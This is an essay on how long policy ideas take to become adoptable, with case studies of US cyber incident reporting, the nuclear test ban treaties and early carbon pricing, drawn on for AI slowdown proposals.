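# How long policy ideas take to become adoptable, and what that implies for AI slowdown proposals

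## What a lead time is and how a policy idea becomes available

Governments often adopt policies that somebody proposed years or decades earlier. In between, people draft the idea, estimate its cost, argue over it and find an office with the power to act on it. Most of this work happens in quiet times, but it matters most in a crisis, when officials who suddenly want to act tend to pick from existing proposals. A crisis may one day make governments willing to slow the development of artificial intelligence, as proposals that reached a wide public through an open letter in March 2023 suggest doing. Will a usable proposal exist by then?

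A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the speed of frontier AI development, which is work on the most capable systems of the day. A pause is a slowdown that stops specified work for a period. Pacing, a term from 2026, is a slowdown that limits the rate of progress without stopping it. Nuclear test bans, carbon taxes and bank rescues also began as proposals, and their histories can help show how much preparation a slowdown would need. Comparing such different cases requires the same set of dates for each.

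### Five dates

1. First public statement: someone proposes the policy in a speech, article or report that others can read.
2. Worked-out design: a written text sets out who must do what, and how.
3. Official consideration: at least one government formally weighs the idea.
4. Adoption: a legislature passes the law, an agency issues the rule, or states agree on the final text of a treaty.
5. Entry into force: the duty begins to bind the people or states it covers.

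An idea is *adoptable* once it has a written design, a body with authority to adopt it, and at least one government officially considering it. Its *lead time* runs from its first public statement to the day it becomes adoptable, and its *waiting time* runs from that day to adoption. Suppose an economist proposes a tax in 2000, a parliamentary committee takes it up in 2006, a full draft appears in 2009, and parliament passes it in 2012 with effect from 2014. The lead time is nine years because there was no full draft until 2009. The waiting time is three years, which excludes the two years between the tax's passage and its taking effect.

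Researchers and drafters can shorten a lead time even without public demand, but waiting time depends far more on elections, opponents and events. A crisis can help a proposal get adopted if only its waiting time remains, but probably not if its text still has to be written.

Political scientists make a similar distinction. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, describes a model in which ideas pass through two windows. In the "agenda window", advocates join a problem to a solution to form a proposal. In the "decision window", they try to get it adopted, which vetoes or the balance of seats between parties can prevent. A 2024 revision of the model holds that the agenda window usually produces only a commitment to act, with the content left to later bargaining. If so, many ideas that look ready are still some way from being adoptable.

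### Friedman's claim about crises

The best-known argument for keeping policy proposals ready comes from the economist Milton Friedman's preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*. "Only a crisis – actual or perceived – produces real change," he wrote, and when it comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around." He thought the job of people like himself was to develop alternatives to existing policy and keep them alive until politicians needed them.

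Friedman made two claims there, that change needs a crisis and that the existing stock of ideas determines what the change contains, and the evidence for them differs. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, an essay for people who want to influence AI policy in Washington, accepts his account "at about 90% strength", with a reservation about the word "only". According to the essay, congressional staff are easy to meet and often sympathetic, but they do nothing because they are waiting for an event that will bring the subject up anyway, and they regard pushing earlier as pointless or even harmful. A reader replied that the Trump administration had made many changes far outside the accepted range without an emergency, unless every unmet wish counts as a crisis. This is a strong objection, because Friedman's phrase "actual or perceived" lets a defender find a crisis behind almost any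 reform after the fact.

The claim about content is easier to check, because we can look for a text that predates the event. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act the month after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to gabsherm's *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the core of the act was a set of existing surveillance proposals that had lacked political support. This mechanism doesn't favor good ideas over bad ones. Another reader of the Friedman essay warned that an official in a crisis should expect many ready-made proposals, from groups that differ widely in foresight and honesty.

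### Kingdon's streams and the tests an idea must pass

Friedman said little about how an idea comes to be lying around in usable form. The political scientist John Kingdon proposed a theory of this in 1984. According to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, Kingdon based it on interviews with more than 240 participants in US federal policymaking, mainly in health and transportation.

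Kingdon pictured three streams running through government side by side. He rejected the textbook sequence in which officials identify a problem, civil servants draw up the options and a minister picks the best one. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to see as needing action. The policy stream consists of proposals and the specialists who work on them. The politics stream consists of elections, the national mood and pressure from organized groups. Large changes become possible in a *policy window*, a short period when attention, a usable solution and political willingness coincide. Someone generally has to bring these together. Kingdon used the term *policy entrepreneurs* for the politicians, lobbyists or researchers who do this by promoting a solution and attaching it to a problem when a window opens. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write in *Multiple streams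 analysis* that many windows open but most close before anyone can use them.

Within the policy stream, proposals compete, and Kingdon found five tests that the survivors tend to pass:

- Technical feasibility. Will the measure work once officials carry it out?
- Fit with specialists' values. Do the people who work on the subject find it acceptable in principle?
- Tolerable cost. Expensive ideas often survive only in slimmed-down versions.
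- Public acceptability, at least among the part of the public that matters for the issue.
- Receptive politicians. Is there a reasonable chance that elected decision makers will listen?

Whether an AI slowdown passes the first test depends largely on verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply.

Ideas seldom meet all five criteria as first written. Kingdon used the term *softening up* for the slow process of circulating and revising an idea until it is acceptable to specialists and officials. Advocates try the idea out over lunch, publish papers, testify at hearings and push draft bills they expect to fail, and they revise the proposal in response to what they hear.

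This is also why attention moves quickly while solutions form slowly. Officials have little time and can follow only a few subjects, so one vivid event can turn thousands of them to a new problem in a day, without their having to agree on anything. A solution has to get past researchers, congressional staff, budget offices and interest groups, any of whom may send it back for changes, and each round takes months. By the time a proposal begun during the crisis has been through all of them, officials have usually moved on to other subjects. People who want a policy adopted therefore write it first and look for a suitable problem later, which researchers call solutions chasing problems. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists. If so, having a proposal ready also helps keep the policy window open.

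Events alone have less effect than Friedman's sentence suggests. A *focusing event* is a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem. Signé cites Thomas Birkland's finding that such events do not automatically open policy windows. Whether they do depends largely on whether the cause is clear and whether organized groups are ready to use the moment. Kingdon thought that a disaster holds attention mainly when it confirms a worry "already in the back of people's minds".

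The theory's flexibility makes it weak for forecasting. Scholars have applied it in at least 65 countries, and Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 serious applications between 2000 and 2014, but they concede that few of the studies go into much depth and that the streams work as a flexible metaphor. An analyst can nearly always find three streams meeting in a reform that succeeded. The theory explains well why preparation has to come early, but it gives no number of years.

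### Acute and incubated innovations

Some policies seem to become adoptable without years of development. In *Political Innovation in America* (1984), the political scientist Nelson Polsby examined eight American initiatives in foreign, science and domestic policy and sorted innovations into two types. People within the decision process devise an *acute* innovation quickly, and few object. An *incubated* innovation starts far from power and develops over years of research and dispute. A critical review in Kirkus Reviews lists the Truman Doctrine, the antipoverty Community Action Programs and civilian control of atomic energy as acute, and Medicare, the Peace Corps and the Council of Economic Advisers as incubated. The other two initiatives Polsby examined were the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and the National Science Foundation.

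In *Institutional innovation*, Galston and McElvein apply the distinction to the founding of government bodies. They class the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created after the September 11 attacks, as acute, the Environmental Protection Agency as incubated, and the Federal Reserve as in between. They observe that incubated ideas tend to get caught up in partisan politics during the long process of moving from private research to public view.

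A proposal to slow AI is unlikely to be adopted through acute innovation, so it probably needs to be prepared in advance. Under Polsby's conditions, acute innovation needs a small circle of insiders, a short list of options and broad agreement, while the case for slowing AI has come largely from outside government and meets open opposition. A policy can also look more acute than it was. The PATRIOT Act looks acute if its lead time is counted from September 11, but much less so if it is counted from the origin of its surveillance provisions.

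### The Overton window

Politicians may be unwilling to support a proposal even when it is finished. The *Overton window* is the range of policies that politicians can support without losing their standing. (A policy window is a period of time.) Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center, a think tank in Michigan, and his colleagues named it after him following his death in 2003 (Lehman 2009). Politicians' own preferences have little effect on the window's limits. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window* quotes a definition that emphasizes what politicians "believe they can support and still win re-election". The Mackinac Center therefore advises advocates of an idea outside the window to build public support first and to expect politicians to follow.

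An idea can be inside the window without being adoptable. A popular demand that nobody has drafted into text is inside the window, but its lead time is still running. A complete draft that a government has studied and shelved can stay outside for decades, accumulating waiting time. Advocates of shelved drafts care so much about crises because a crisis can move the window in weeks, far faster than anyone can write a statute or a treaty.

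### A worked example: reporting cyberattacks in the United States

Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to find a strategy for defending the country against cyberattacks. Its March 2020 report made 82 recommendations, and number 5.2.2 called for a national law on reporting cyber incidents. At the time, the government relied on companies to report incidents voluntarily. Nine months later, the SolarWinds breach became public. Intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to network software that federal agencies used. In March 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act.

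| Date | Incident reporting law |
|---|---|
| First public statement | Uncertain; March 2020 at the latest |
| Worked-out design | March 2020, on a generous reading |
| Official consideration | March 2020, by a commission that Congress created |
| Adoption | March 2022 |
| Entry into force | Reporting duty still pending in November 2026 |

Based on these dates, the waiting time was 24 months, with nine before the breach and fifteen after. Under a stricter definition, a recommendation is not a design, so the waiting time starts at the first full bill and part of those 24 months counts as lead time instead.

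The example supports Friedman's second claim fairly well, because the commission had published the idea before SolarWinds made it urgent. It is harder to say how much that one breach contributed, since SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) also cites the attack on the Colonial Pipeline and the fear of cyberattacks linked to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Congress acted after several alarms, and fifteen months is a long time for a policy window to stay open.

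Other recommendations in the same report suggest that a crisis is neither necessary nor sufficient for adoption. The commission also asked for a National Cyber Director, and Congress created the post through its routine annual defense bill for 2021. Both chambers had passed the final text days before the breach became public. Congress has still not enacted recommendation 4.7.1, a national law requiring companies to tell consumers about data breaches, even though it came from the same commission and its supporters could cite the same breach.

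Gabsherm, who uses the Solarium report as a model for people preparing AI policy, writes that roughly 80% of its recommendations were put into effect over the following five years. The commission's successor project counts fewer. Its *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) rates 35% of the original 82 as fully implemented and another 34% as nearing implementation. The 80% figure fits only the 2024 count, and only if it includes the 32% then nearing implementation as well as the 48% fully implemented, up from 22% in 2021. Adoption can also be reversed. The number of fully implemented recommendations fell from 39 to 29 in the year after the 2024 count, which Ma blames on budget cuts and unstable leadership at the agencies concerned.

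The lowest grade on Ma's scale is for proposals that nobody expects to advance soon but that are "ready to be taken up if future crises spur action". An official scorecard therefore includes a grade for *seeding*, the practice of developing and circulating a proposal before there is political demand for it.

A policy can also count as implemented before it takes effect. Ma counts the incident reporting law as fully implemented because Congress passed it, but Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that in November 2026 only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which must write the detailed rule, proposed one in April 2024, missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and sent a final version to the White House on October 1, 2026. Once the rule takes effect, companies that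 run critical infrastructure will have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. More than four and a half years have passed since adoption, over twice the waiting time. Such a delay may be tolerable for a danger that grows slowly, but Gabsherm expects AI to go from fairly limited to capable of large-scale harm in a matter of years. If so, a law with a similar delay could take effect after the events it was meant to prevent.

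### Two problems of measurement

The start of a lead time is hard to fix, because almost every idea has an ancestor. The idea behind American incident reporting is older than the Solarium Commission, since a 2016 European Union directive already required operators of essential services to report serious incidents. The choice of starting point can also change how a case is classified. Kirkus Reviews objected that Polsby's Peace Corps case counts as incubated only because he traced it to much older ideas about national service and voluntary youth groups. Measured from the campaign speech in which John F. Kennedy floated the idea to students at the University of Michigan, the Peace Corps was one of the quicker innovations in the book. Even a famous sentence can be misdated. A page of the UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, dates Friedman's remark about crises to 1962, when his book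 first appeared, but he wrote the preface that contains it twenty years later.

A reasonable rule is to count from the earliest public statement that names both the action and the kind of body that would take it, which excludes vaguer precursors. Someone may later find an earlier statement that qualifies, so a lead time measured this way is a minimum.

The other difficulty is that an idea usually changes before it is adopted. In a passage reproduced on the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* page, Kingdon describes drafters amending proposals in response to reaction and floating them again, and says that new combinations of old elements change the stock of ideas more than wholly new ones. Revision can continue after adoption. Two years after Congress voted, many of the comments on the 2024 draft of the incident reporting rule asked for a narrower scope and a lighter burden, so the proposal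 again faced Kingdon's test of tolerable cost.

One way to decide whether a proposal is still the same idea is to track its core obligation, meaning who must do or stop doing what, and record changes of scope separately. By that standard, incident reporting remained one idea throughout, because every version required companies to tell the government about serious attacks. AI slowdown proposals are harder to sort. A call to stop training large models for six months and a scheme to limit the yearly rate of progress have the same aim but impose different duties. If they count as one idea, the later scheme is dated from the earlier call and looks several years further along than if it is dated from 2026.

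## The nuclear test ban, 1954 to 1996

The nuclear test ban is one of Polsby's eight cases. Its core obligation, that states stop testing nuclear weapons by exploding them, stayed the same for decades, while its scope changed several times. Rival powers first stopped testing informally, then signed a treaty in 1963 that banned tests everywhere except underground. In 1996 they agreed on a ban without exceptions, which is still not in force.

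### From Castle Bravo to a moratorium

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific in a test code-named Castle Bravo. The testers expected a yield of 8 megatons and got 15. Radioactive fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to one man's death (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003).

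On April 2, 1954, just over a month (32 days) after the explosion, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" on test explosions in a speech to the House of the People (*Parliamentary Debates*, 1954). He wanted this even if an end to producing and stockpiling the bombs had to wait for a larger agreement, and he wanted a subcommittee of the UN Disarmament Commission to take it up. The speech qualifies as the idea's first public statement because he named both an action and a body to consider it.

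The superpowers largely ignored the call, although according to The Wire's *Homi Bhabha, Jawaharlal Nehru and the Bomb* it put a test ban firmly on the disarmament agenda. President Eisenhower discussed a moratorium with his National Security Council in May 1954 and saw propaganda value in it. But the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons program, wanted to keep testing, and he was reluctant to oppose the commission.

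Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic presidential candidate, made a halt to hydrogen bomb tests part of his 1956 campaign and lost to Eisenhower that November. Twenty-one months later, Eisenhower offered a halt himself. Stevenson's campaign may have helped with what Kingdon calls softening up, but Burr and Montford put the turning point in 1958. By then, Eisenhower had brought scientists into the White House in response to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. They told him that inspectors could verify a ban and that a ban would preserve the American lead. On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests. It had finished a large series nine days earlier, and the United States was about to begin one.

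Before answering, Eisenhower proposed a meeting of scientists. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21, 1958, to work out how to detect violations. The day after it ended, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Treaty talks opened on October 31, after all three countries had hurried through a last round of tests.

Within weeks, the Soviets proposed a draft treaty of five short articles that relied on the experts' detection network. On a generous reading, this made a comprehensive ban adoptable less than five years after Nehru's speech. Western delegates rejected the draft, partly because it set up no organization to run the network. If a design has to include such an organization, the ban became adoptable only in 1961, when the Western side began submitting full drafts.

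### What seismology could detect

The chance of detecting a secret test depended on where it took place. A test in the air gives off sound, radio waves and radioactive debris, and the sound of an undersea test travels far through water. A deep underground test may be detectable only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains that the experts had data from just one underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test of September 1957. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves of similar size.

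The experts relied on the first movement of the ground to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every station, while in an earthquake it should first move down at some of them. The method needed clear readings from several places. It also needed trustworthy staff, because switching a few wires at a station could reverse its reading. Western delegates therefore refused to depend on stations that the host country ran alone.

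The smaller the tests the network had to identify, the more stations it needed. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The British suggested 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers, which would identify 90% of events at five kilotons or more, and both sides agreed to recommend a similar system. The Soviets estimated that it would leave 20 doubtful events a year, and the Americans estimated 100. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, inspectors would have had to search 40 to 80 square miles for each event. The conference did not settle who could order an inspection.

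This technical agreement lasted less than five months. On January 5, 1959, the American delegation told the Soviets that Hardtack II, a new series of underground tests in Nevada, had raised the estimate of the network's threshold from five kilotons to about 20. Only two of the eight explosions had produced adequate data. An Air Force seismologist then told Congress that the Soviet Union and China had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that the network could not distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales put the true figure at about zero. Soviet scientists disputed the American numbers and some Air Force scientists doubted them too, but the work was so classified that no one found the error for several years.

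Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, raised a further worry in 1959. If a country exploded a bomb inside a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of being crushed, and the seismic signal would be far weaker. Latter thought this technique, called *decoupling*, could reduce the signal by a factor of up to 300, but a government panel thought a factor of ten was more likely. Hiding a ten-kiloton bomb this way would take a cavity of about a million cubic meters. Even so, Eisenhower concluded in July 1959 that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests". By 1965, American researchers planning a cavity for a 100-ton explosion had spent more than $3.2 million without starting to build it.

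In February 1960, the United States proposed to ban underground tests only above seismic magnitude 4.75, the level at which it thought the network could identify them. The Soviets accepted the number in March, on condition that a moratorium covered smaller tests. Nobody yet knew how that magnitude translated into explosive yield. Richards and Zavales give three formulas for the relation, in which *m* is magnitude, *Y* is yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

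| Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|
| American assumption in 1960: *m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y* | About 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, as published in 1981: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* | About 10 kilotons |
| Main Soviet site, as published in 1992: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* | About 2.5 kilotons |

Because rock conditions differ between the two sites, the limit would have held Soviet tests to about a quarter of the yield it allowed in Nevada. The Americans had unknowingly proposed a limit that heavily favored them.

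### How many inspections each side would accept

Negotiators hoped that visits to the site would settle the doubtful cases. The two sides' offers for inspections on Soviet territory came closer together over three years but never met:

| Date | Western offer, per year | Soviet offer, per year |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | 0 |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
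| January 1963 | 8 to 10, with private authority to settle for 5 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | No number put forward | 0 |

By January 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were in reality two or three inspection visits a year apart. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought the inspectors would be spies. He had some reason to, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. He also believed that an American negotiator had offered him two to four visits, but the negotiator denied it.

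American officials disagreed about how much verification was enough, a question that any agreed limit on AI would also raise. Some wanted to be nearly certain of catching a violation. Others, including Secretary of State Christian Herter, would accept a risk of exposure high enough to deter cheating. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, argued that the country was in more danger without a treaty than with an imperfect one. But a treaty needed two-thirds of the Senate, and conservatives there already thought the American terms too soft. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number of inspections would have been enough.

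In hindsight, the technical case for many inspections was weak. Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even without the Geneva network. They estimate that the network would have done about ten times better if governments had built it. Officials in 1960 could not have known all of this. The method that finally worked compares surface waves with waves that pass through the Earth's interior, because earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions do. It came too late for the talks, and seismologists refined it by observing the underground tests that a comprehensive ban would have prevented. The mistaken earthquake counts are harder to excuse, since outside scientists could have corrected them sooner if they had seen the data.

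### The moratorium and its collapse

While the diplomats argued, the three powers stopped testing for 34 months. They had no treaty, inspectors or agreed end date. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume but continued the halt voluntarily. France, which was not part of the halt, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

The best chance of turning the moratorium into a treaty came that spring. The negotiators had agreed on the outline of the magnitude threshold and left the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium on smaller tests to a summit in Paris in May. On May 1, the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the prospect of agreement disappeared.

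The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin. It had clearly been preparing for some time. The American laboratories had not even had permission to buy cable, in case the purchase looked like a plan to break the moratorium. They managed a small underground test two weeks after the Soviets resumed. On October 30, the Soviets exploded the largest bomb in history, at 50 megatons or more.

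The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, almost as many as the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had exploded in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that the Soviets had done much of the preliminary research for their new test series during the moratorium. The informal halt was quick to arrange, but it did not stop weapons design, and a side that prepared in secret could choose when to end it.

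### How leaving out underground tests made a treaty possible

On April 13, 1959, Eisenhower proposed getting around the inspection dispute by banning only the tests that each country could detect from outside the other's borders. Khrushchev refused, saying the Americans would go on testing underground and in space. On August 27, 1962, the United States and Britain presented two complete draft treaties, a comprehensive one with inspections and a short partial one without them. The Soviets rejected both.

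The Cuban missile crisis came two months later. It increased interest in an agreement, but at first the two sides went back to arguing about inspections, and Khrushchev dismissed a partial ban until late spring 1963. After secret letters between the leaders, Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech on June 10, and on July 2 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Talks began in Moscow on July 15. Ten days later, the negotiators agreed on a text that was nearly identical to the Western draft of the previous August and had no provisions for verification.

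Negotiators agreed on the text nine months after the Cuban crisis ended, and the draft had been complete before the crisis began. This fits Friedman's claim that people responding to a crisis draw on existing proposals. It is less clear how much the crisis contributed, because there were other pressures for a treaty. Khrushchev was also quarreling with China and wanted to isolate it, and after the huge test series of 1961 and 1962, scientists were warning about radioactive iodine in milk.

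The three governments signed the treaty on August 5, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on September 24 (Richards and Zavales give September 29). It entered into force on October 10, eleven weeks after the text was ready. Kennedy had to make concessions to win the votes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, supported the treaty on four conditions, including an extensive program of underground tests.

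### The hotline and the Baruch Plan

The Washington–Moscow hotline was much easier to adopt. Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, publicly called for a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders in March 1960, and the American disarmament plan of April 1962 included faster communication between governments. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The two countries signed an agreement on June 20, 1963, less than eight months after the crisis ended, and the link, a teletype circuit, opened on August 30. Neither side had to give up weapons or admit inspectors, and Kennedy did not need the Senate's consent.

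The Baruch Plan had an even shorter lead time and never came close to working. In March 1946, an American government committee published a detailed scheme for an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14. It had a written design, a UN body to consider it and a government's support, so it was adoptable ten months after Hiroshima. The timing also seemed favorable because only one country had the bomb.

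The plan failed mainly over the order of steps. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, wanted a ban first and controls afterward. It also rejected Baruch's demand that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators. The commission approved the plan in December 1946 with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without them, and the Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949. The same dispute over order returned in the test ban talks of the mid-1950s. Nehru's proposed standstill avoided part of the problem because countries would stop testing but keep the weapons they had.

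### Whether the partial treaty was worth having

Critics object that the 1963 treaty moved testing underground without slowing the arms race, and the number of later tests supports them. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week, and see little effect from the treaty on weapons development. Burr and Montford go further and argue that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons because it made underground testing routine.

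The treaty's defenders can point first to a reduction in fallout, the problem that had started the campaign. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China refused to sign and kept testing there, but they eventually stopped too. China held its last atmospheric test in 1980. The health benefit was probably large. An American government study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

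Defenders also say the treaty made later agreements easier to reach. Kennedy's arms control agency predicted in February 1963 that a test ban would do little by itself to stop the spread of nuclear weapons but would improve the chances of other measures. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and in 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, close to a figure that an American adviser had suggested in 1959. This is weaker evidence than the drop in fallout, since the later agreements might have come anyway. Serious work on a comprehensive ban stopped for a generation, apart from a brief attempt in the late 1970s. The partial treaty may have contributed to that delay, since it removed the danger that most worried the public.

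### The comprehensive treaty and the state of the norm in 2026

Negotiations for a full ban resumed in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which can adopt a text only by consensus. They ended without consensus on August 9, 1996 (Hall 2026, *30 years later*). India, whose prime minister had made the original proposal, blocked agreement. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which needed only a majority and adopted it on September 10. President Clinton signed the treaty two weeks later with the pen Kennedy had used for the partial treaty (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*).

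| Date | Partial ban | Comprehensive ban |
|---|---|---|
| First public statement | April 1959 | April 1954 |
| Worked-out design | August 1962 | Late 1958, on a generous reading |
| Official consideration | April 1959 | May 1954 |
| Adoption | July 1963 | September 1996 |
| Entry into force | October 1963 | Still pending in December 2026 |
| Lead time | 3 years 4 months | Under 5 years |
| Waiting time | 11 months | Almost 38 years |

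If the partial ban counts as a narrower version of Nehru's standstill, the idea took more than nine years to go from first statement to adoption. The great majority of the time before the comprehensive ban was adopted was spent waiting.

The rules for entry into force explain much of the delay since 1996. The partial treaty needed ratification by three countries, while the comprehensive treaty needs it from 44 named states with nuclear technology. Baruah lists eight of these that had not ratified at an earlier count: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States. Russia became the ninth when it withdrew its ratification in 2023. Support elsewhere is nearly universal, with 179 ratifications by September 2026, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

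Countries have mostly behaved as if the ban were in force. The United States last tested in 1992, China in 1996, India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2017. The treaty's monitoring system is also running, with 170 seismic stations, the same number that negotiators discussed in 1960. But short-notice inspections, which divided the two sides in 1963, are still unavailable because they can begin only when the treaty enters into force, as the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) points out.

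This matters more now because the United States has accused China and Russia of secret low-yield tests. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that both countries deny this. One accusation concerns an event at China's Lop Nur site in June 2020, but the available seismic data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association. In autumn 2025, President Trump ordered American testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, found the order hard to interpret because it could refer to nuclear explosions or missile tests and was addressed to a department that does not test warheads.

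Concern about hidden tests has also returned. On September 30, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, explains that the experiment imitated decoupling, the method Latter described in 1959.

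Inspections may still come about by another route. In 2005, the Arms Control Association and other groups proposed voluntary confidence-building measures at test sites, and some governments dismissed them as premature. In October 2026, 21 years later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China for mutual visits to nuclear sites.

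## Carbon pricing, from economic theory to law

A single legislature can adopt a carbon price, which makes polluters pay for each ton of carbon dioxide they release, whereas the 1963 test ban needed three rival governments to agree. Even so, the first national carbon tax came in 1990, seventy years after the economic theory behind it. The delay is much shorter if we count from the first proposals to price carbon itself.

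### How a tax and a cap work

Governments can set a carbon price with a tax or with tradable permits. The idea of the tax goes back to Arthur Pigou, a Cambridge economist who published *The Economics of Welfare* in 1920. Pigou noticed that factory smoke imposes large costs on a town, such as dirty laundry and damaged buildings, and that the factory's owner pays none of them. A *Pigouvian tax* charges the owner for the harm. If the tax on each ton of emissions equals the damage that one more ton does, the owner will cut emissions wherever cutting costs less than the damage.

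The idea of tradable permits came later. In 1960, Ronald Coase argued that people could settle conflicts over pollution by bargaining if the law defined their rights clearly and transaction costs were low. Those costs are high when thousands of people share the same air. The economists Thomas Crocker and John Dales proposed organized markets instead, Crocker for air pollution in 1966 and Dales for water pollution in 1968. In Dales's scheme, an approach now called *cap and trade*, a public board decides how much pollution to allow, issues one right for each ton, and lets polluters trade the rights.

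Suppose two firms emit 100 tons each, and the government wants to reduce the total to 150 tons. Each firm can cut up to 50 tons, at a cost of $10 a ton for Firm A and $40 a ton for Firm B. The government could order equal cuts, charge a tax of $20 a ton, or give each firm 75 free permits and let them trade, with permits selling for $20 each.

| | Equal cuts | Tax | Cap with free permits |
|---|---|---|---|
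| Firm A cuts | 25 tons | 50 tons | 50 tons |
| Firm B cuts | 25 tons | 0 tons | 0 tons |
| Total cost of cutting | $1,250 | $500 | $500 |
| Firm A's bill | $250 | $1,500 | $0 |
| Firm B's bill | $1,000 | $2,000 | $500 |
| Government revenue | $0 | $3,000 | $0 |

Under both the tax and the cap, the firm that can cut emissions cheaply does all the cutting, so the same reduction costs $500 instead of $1,250. But the firms pay much more under the tax than with free permits. With free permits, Firm A breaks even by selling its 25 spare permits to Firm B, while under the tax the two firms pay the government a total of $3,000. (They would pay the same amount if the government sold the permits at $20 each.) This helps explain why industries have usually fought taxes harder than permits.

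The tax and the cap also give different results if the government misjudges the costs. If cutting actually costs Firm A $25 a ton, a $20 tax produces no cuts. The cap still holds emissions to 150 tons, but permits become more expensive.

### From theory to small trials

*A History of Pricing Pollution* (Banzhaf, 2020) finds little sign of the usual history, in which economists of the 1960s took up Pigou's tax and applied it to pollution. For about thirty years after Pigou developed the theory, economists mostly treated smoke and similar harms as curiosities. Allen Kneese's 1964 plan for charges on water pollution, the first detailed one, did not mention Pigou, and neither Crocker nor Dales cited him in proposing permits. They drew more on American work about farmland, rivers and other shared resources. A 1959 report for the RAND Corporation recommended a "smog tax", but nobody seems to have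 noticed it again for ten years. For several decades, hardly anyone kept pollution taxes alive in the way Friedman recommended.

Kneese also made the idea more practical. He admitted that nobody could yet measure the damage from one more ton of waste, which a true Pigouvian tax requires. He proposed instead that officials choose a water quality standard and adjust the charge by trial and error until polluters met it. Economists then had to show only that a price or a permit market would meet the official standard at the lowest cost, without knowing the ideal amount of pollution, as *Efficiency without Optimality* recounts.

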